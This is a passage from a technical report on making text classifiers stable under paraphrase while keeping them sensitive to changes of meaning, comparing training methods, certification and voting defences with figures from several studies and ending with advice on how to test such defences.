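The results of Bellibatlu and colleagues allow one similar comparison for judges. When the instructions changed, Mistral's reasoning model, Magistral Small, lost 14.0 points of agreement on facts and 12.4 on coherence. The company's ordinary model, Mistral Small, lost 11.4 and 12.6. The differences between the two models are well within the margin of error, so there is no sign that reasoning made this judge more stable.

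## Can training make predictions stable without making them blind to meaning?

Training a classifier to ignore paraphrases can also teach it to ignore changes of meaning. In an extreme case, the X-ray model ended up answering "Yes" to everything because its training rewarded only matching answers. A milder version can occur even when training also rewards correct labels.

### Why a distance limit causes trouble

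Tramèr and colleagues explain the problem with images, where robustness means the same prediction everywhere within a distance ε of the original. Suppose that x is the original, x₁ is an image with the same correct label, and x₂ is an image with a different one. The definition is safe only if

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂)

for every such pair. If some x₂ is closer to x than some x₁, no value of ε works. A small ε leaves x₁ outside the protected region, where the classifier may make a fickle error. An ε large enough to include x₁ also includes x₂, so a classifier that is robust within that distance must make an obstinate error on x₂.

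A better distance measure would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With a perfect measure, we could classify every new input correctly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled example.

They also tested a model that classifies handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change the model's correct prediction. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. People agreed on a new label for 88% of them, but the model's predictions matched people's labels on only 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even when an edit had changed which digit people saw. On 100 images altered by a program, the model matched people's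 labels 63% of the time.

On the program's images that people had relabeled, a model without this kind of protection gave the new label 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five robust models. Some of the five were not designed for changes this large, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of models against increasingly large changes, and the larger the changes, the less the models agreed with people.

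The same problem can arise in text. Suppose we measure a reordering by adding up how many places each word moves. Turning "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching a child suffer there is no pleasure" moves four words by five places and five words by four places, for a total of 40. Turning "The bank sued the regulator" into "The regulator sued the bank" moves two words by three places, for a total of 6. Any limit high enough to allow the first change, which preserves the meaning, also allows the second, which reverses who sued whom.

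Distances between embeddings can fail in the same way. In the four older language models described earlier, a sentence was typically closer to its role-swapped version than to its passive version. Similarly, the method in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) could not reliably distinguish changes of scope, such as a different quantifier or time range, from faithful paraphrases. Raising the number of examples from 20 to 100 per class did not help.

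However, this argument is about distances, not invariance itself. A classifier that labels every text correctly makes neither kind of error. Training could therefore reduce both kinds of error if it uses real paraphrases and real changes of meaning instead of a distance limit.

### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen and colleagues looked for the trade-off in text. They trained BERT on MNLI's entailment problems with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with close neighbours in an embedding space at every training step. They then ran two attacks on the trained model. The synonym attack could replace any number of words, and succeeded if the prediction changed. The antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite, and succeeded if the prediction stayed the same.

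| Training method | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Balanced (triplet version) | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER made BERT much more stable when words were replaced with synonyms, but more likely to miss the change in meaning when a word was replaced with an antonym. The effect was larger for RoBERTa, where the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 30.9% to 10.0% and that of antonym attacks rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. BERT's accuracy barely changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown that it had become worse at detecting antonyms.

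The choice of synonyms may be part of the cause. Chen and colleagues chose words with similar embeddings, so SAFER may have treated some opposites, such as "good" and "bad", as interchangeable.

The other results suggest that the trade-off is common but not inevitable. A2T, which trains on rewrites that have fooled the model, made BERT more stable when words were replaced with synonyms, without making it miss more antonyms. On the Quora questions, it reduced both kinds of error in BERT, although RoBERTa missed slightly more antonyms. Chen and colleagues also tried an attack that adds or removes "not". As SAFER training progressed, this attack succeeded more often on the Quora questions, but they found no significant trade-off on MNLI.

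The antonym figures overstate how often the models were wrong, because an antonym doesn't always change the label. In one of the paper's examples, the premise says the weather is great and "we should go out and have fun". Changing "great" to "bad" makes the premise odd, but it still supports the hypothesis that we should have some outdoor activities. The differences between training methods are more informative than the rates, since every method faced the same kind of attack.

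### A loss with two directions

Balanced Adversarial Training, the method in the last row of the table, uses both kinds of edit. For each original x, it makes a version x_s with synonyms and a version x_a with an antonym. It then minimises

L = −log p(x) + λ · max(0, d(x, x_s) − d(x, x_a) + m).

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which is small when the model gives the correct label of x a high probability p(x). The paper prints this term without the minus sign, which would reward wrong answers. In the second term, d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, based on cosine similarity and ranging from 0 to 1. This term falls when the synonym version moves closer to the original or the antonym version moves further away. The margin m sets how much further from the original the antonym version has to be than the synonym version, and λ sets the weight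 of the second term relative to the first.

Suppose m is 1, the value that worked best, and the synonym version is 0.3 from the original and the antonym version 0.1. The second term is then λ × 1.2. If training moves the synonym version to 0.1 and the antonym version to 0.8, the term falls to λ × 0.3. It reaches zero only when the synonym version coincides with the original and the antonym version is as far away as possible.

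The method made BERT more resistant to both attacks than ordinary training did, but the synonym attack still succeeded more than twice as often as it did after SAFER. Another version of the loss, which treats the two distances separately, gave similar results, with success rates of 26.7% for the synonym attack and 35.5% for the antonym attack. On the Quora questions, the triplet version lowered the antonym attack's success rate from 44.9% to 16.2% and the synonym attack's from 21.2% to 15.7%.

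These gains may not carry over to other changes of meaning. The antonyms used in training and in the attack came from the same sets, so BERT may have learned to react to certain words. The loss also pushes the antonym version away without giving it a correct label. MNLI has three labels, so if the right answer changes from entailment to contradiction and the model answers "neutral", the attack has failed but the model is still wrong.

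### Rewriting whole sentences

Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test with syntactic rewrites. It would be simple to design. Training would pull "The regulator was sued by the bank" towards "The bank sued the regulator" and push it away from "The regulator sued the bank". Training needs to do both, because when McCoy and colleagues trained BERT only on invalid inferences from passives, it began to reject valid ones.

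The nearest evidence comes from *NLP Verification*, in which Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. They rewrote each such question by adding typos, changing words and asking a language model, Vicuna, to rephrase it. They then drew a box around the embeddings of the question and its rewrites, and trained the classifier to give the same label everywhere in the box.

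On rewritten test questions, this training raised recall (the share of identity questions that the classifier caught) from 71.9% to 94.7%, but lowered precision (the share of flagged questions that were about identity) from 94.8% to 81.3%. With a larger embedding model, precision on the ordinary test questions fell from 96.7% to 60.2%, so about two in five flagged questions were false alarms. Precision fell much less for a classifier that recognised medical questions. On rewritten questions, its precision fell from 95.2% to 92.4%, while its recall rose from 89.6% to 95.2%.

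This looks like the same trade-off, since the classifiers caught more paraphrases but also wrongly gave the label to more questions. However, Casadio and colleagues drew boxes only around the questions they wanted to catch, which would favour that label even if every rewrite were perfect. They accept the false alarms because a chatbot that denies being a machine could break the law, while an unnecessary disclosure is only a nuisance. The rewrites also mix changes to spelling, vocabulary and grammar, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of syntax.

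### Six kinds of defence

The table compares the main defences by how they work, what they cost and what they guarantee.

| Defence | Mechanism | Main cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases in training | Adds rewrites with the original's label | Generating and checking the rewrites | None |
| Consistency loss | Penalises different outputs for paraphrases | The same, plus choosing the loss's weight | None |
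| Rejecting scrambled text | Adds an "invalid" label | About twice as much training data | None |
| Standard form | Rewrites each input before classifying it | One extra step per text | Covers only changes that the step reverses exactly |
| Voting | Classifies several versions of each text | Several classifications per text | None for whole paraphrases |
| Certification | Proves that no rewrite in a stated set changes the prediction | Special training, and sometimes 100,000 classifications per text | Covers only the stated set |

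Adding paraphrases to the training data is the simplest defence, and it can work very well. *RetiJev* (2026) tested it on a small language model that grades eye diseases from clinical notes. The table shows accuracy with and without one added paraphrase per training case.

| Test notes | Ordinary training | With paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Paraphrased by the program used in training | 83.0% | 99.5% |
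| Paraphrased by a different program | 78.1% | 97.4% |

The last row matters most, because retraining on SCPN's paraphrases may have helped mainly against SCPN's own phrasing. The high accuracy is also some evidence that the model is sensitive to meaning, since it could not grade the notes correctly if it ignored their content. But the test contains no pairs of notes that differ only in one important detail. Also, a language model wrote both sets of paraphrases, and doctors' own rewordings might vary more.

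Paraphrase training doesn't reliably protect against other kinds of attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models that score texts, including retrievers, which rank documents for a search. Training on paraphrases generally gave little protection against swapped words and inserted sentences, though it helped retrievers in some cases. Combining several training methods gave strong protection.

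### When the label is authorship

Paraphrase training works less well for detectors of AI-written text. In the *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) competition, paraphrase and synonym attacks were among the three hardest to resist, even though the teams had the code that generated the attacks.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried both paraphrase training and a contrastive loss on such a detector. A small language model paraphrased some of the training texts, and the researchers kept rewrites with an embedding similarity of at least 0.85. The contrastive loss pulled each text towards its paraphrase and away from texts with the other label.

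Mady and colleagues used three benchmarks. HC3-SI contains summaries, translations and paraphrases, so its AI texts have nearly the same content as the human ones. MAGE covers many subjects and 27 text generators, and RAID includes deliberate attacks. The figures are balanced accuracy for HC3-SI and MAGE and, for RAID, the share of AI texts caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. Not every version was submitted to RAID.

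| Training | HC3-SI | MAGE | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0% | 93.2% | 97.7% |
| Contrastive loss, weight 0.05 | 85.5% | 90.1% | – |
| Contrastive loss, weight 0.1 | 85.0% | 92.6% | 97.2% |
| Paraphrases | 84.5% | 90.4% | – |
| Both | 84.4% | 89.3% | 95.9% |

Every version gained slightly on HC3-SI and lost on MAGE. The gains may be due to chance, because each result comes from a single training run and the baseline's accuracy on a different test had a standard deviation of 0.75 points across runs. The losses on MAGE of around three or four points are less likely to be due to chance.

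Mady and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss made the detector less sensitive to small differences in style, which it needs to tell AI text from human text. This is plausible because the detector classifies texts by authorship, and a paraphrase can change the correct label. If people wrote some of the texts that were paraphrased for training, the detector was learning to label machine-written sentences as human. The study is good evidence against using these methods to detect AI text, but weak evidence against using them for entailment or safety, where a paraphrase should usually leave the correct label unchanged.

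### Rejecting scrambled text

A consistency loss rewards stability, so researchers have also tried rewarding sensitivity to word order directly. In *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) cut training texts into pieces of one, two or three words, shuffled the pieces and labelled the results "invalid". They then trained the model on equal numbers of shuffled and normal texts, with "invalid" as an extra label.

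The models flagged 92% to 100% of shuffled test inputs and wrongly flagged only 0.07% to 3.15% of normal ones. A BERT model trained on MNLI also detected scrambled problems from ANLI, a dataset it was not trained on.

The effect on HANS was much weaker. A model can recognise scrambled text without tracking who did what to whom. Accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38.1% on invalid inferences from a run of words in the premise, and from 2.7% to 11.5% on those from a complete clause. Guessing would score 50%, so BERT still relied heavily on both shortcuts.

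Forced Invalidation might also weaken structural invariance. Moving a clause to the front of a sentence changes the word order, as do some constructions in poetry and dialects. A model that has learned to treat unusual order as a sign of damage might reject such sentences. The wrongly rejected inputs above came from ordinary test sets, so they can't rule this out.

### Standard forms and voting

Another approach is to convert every input to a standard form before the classifier reads it. This works very well when the attack can be reversed exactly. Mady and colleagues used it against homoglyphs, which are letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. A detector without a defence caught 11.1% of AI texts disguised this way. Including disguised texts in training raised that to 85.8%, and converting the letters back before classification raised it further to 97.0%, the same rate as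 for undisguised texts.

The timing of the conversion mattered. When the researchers also converted the training data, 35.4% of the RAID texts became duplicates, which they removed, so the detector was no longer trained on any disguised examples. The conversion doesn't help with paraphrases, because no table lists each sentence's original form.

A program could standardize grammar by turning every passive sentence into an active one. If it worked perfectly, "The regulator was sued by the bank" would become "The bank sued the regulator", while "The regulator sued the bank" would stay the same. The classifier could then remain sensitive to word order without having to handle both voices. But language models often make mistakes when they change a sentence's voice, and the conversion would also remove differences in emphasis, which can matter for sentiment or stance.

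Voting avoids choosing a single form. The program makes several versions of a text, classifies each and outputs the most common label. *CluCERT* (2025) uses a word-level version of this idea:

g(x) = the label c with the highest P[f(T(x)) = c],

where T(x) is a random version of x in which similar words replace some of the originals. The result is stable against a small number of word changes, because most of the versions will be the same whichever of two similar texts the program started from.

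That reasoning may not hold for whole paraphrases. Suppose a classifier is right about active sentences and wrong about passives, and a paraphrasing program keeps the original voice 70% of the time. About 70% of the votes will be right for an active sentence and about 70% will be wrong for a passive one, so voting doesn't change the final labels. Voting helps only if the program produces a similar mixture of constructions from either sentence. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, taking the most common result across paraphrases did not change one small model's accuracy.

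### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that a prediction stays the same for every rewrite in a stated set. In *S-GBT* (2026), the set contains every text made by replacing any of the words with their listed synonyms. If each word in a 20-word sentence has eight synonyms, that is 9²⁰ texts, or about 12 billion billion, too many to test one by one. The set leaves out rewrites that make a sentence passive, move a clause or add a word. The synonyms are chosen by distance between embeddings, so the guarantee may also cover some rewrites that change the meaning.

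Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extended certification to reordering, inserting and deleting words. For reordering, their method divides a text into random groups of λ words, shuffles the words within each group and classifies many shuffled copies. If p_A is the share of copies with the most common label and p_B the share with the second most common, the prediction is safe against any reordering with a total movement of up to

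R = λ(p_A − p_B).

Movement is the total number of places that words move, as in the earlier example. If λ is 20, p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, then R is 16. That covers swapping "bank" and "regulator", a movement of 6, so a classifier that has to identify the claimant would be certified to make an obstinate error. It doesn't cover moving the clause about the suffering child, a movement of 40. Since R can't exceed λ, covering that move would require shuffling groups of at least 40 words.

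With the best settings for each test, the method correctly classified and certified an average of 90.2% of texts, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 91.2%. This average includes certified texts whatever their value of R, and the share of certified texts falls as the required R rises.

The tasks were also to classify news topics and review sentiment, where the words alone are often enough. For BERT on film reviews, certified accuracy at the highest level of shuffling was 91.8%, slightly above the model's ordinary accuracy of 91.5%. This is good evidence that these labels rarely depend on word order, but little evidence about whether the method is safe for labels that do. When Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to compare successful reordering attacks with the originals, it rated only 53% to 63% of them as similar in meaning. Many of the rewrites the certificate is meant to protect against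 may therefore need a new label.

Certification also took a lot of computation, because the method used 100,000 random copies of each text. Even then, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

The boxes in the study by Casadio and colleagues come closest to certifying paraphrases, because they can include whole-sentence rewrites. After the medical classifier was trained on the boxes, one verification program could prove that it gave a single label throughout 82.2% of them, compared with 38.2% when the rewrites were only added to the training data. A more precise program raised the 82.2% figure to 88.4%.

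But the proof applies only to points in the box, which may exclude new paraphrases and include sentences with a different meaning. When asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", Vicuna wrote "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which isn't a question about identity. If the box includes that sentence, the classifier is guaranteed to misclassify it as one.

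### How to test a defence

The first requirement is a test on constructions absent from the defence's training data. If those data contain passives and fronted clauses, the test could use sentences such as "It was the bank that sued the regulator". The test rewrites should also come from a different program from the one that produced the training rewrites, as in *RetiJev*, or preferably from people.

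Every rewrite needs a control that uses the same construction but changes the correct label. For the sentence above, the control is "It was the regulator that sued the bank". The classifier should get credit only if it labels the original, the rewrite and both controls correctly. The word counter from the first section would score zero despite its perfect structural invariance. A classifier that labels 90% of individual sentences correctly will get all four right only 66% of the time if its errors are independent, which is a reason to compare defences with an undefended model on the same groups instead of setting a fixed pass mark.

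Accuracy on ordinary text should also stay the same for each label. It should be measured on a task where word order matters, so film reviews are a poor choice. A single average can hide a shift from one kind of error to another. After the medical classifier described above was trained on the boxes, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 94.2% to 95.3% on ordinary questions, but its precision fell by about two points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed question.
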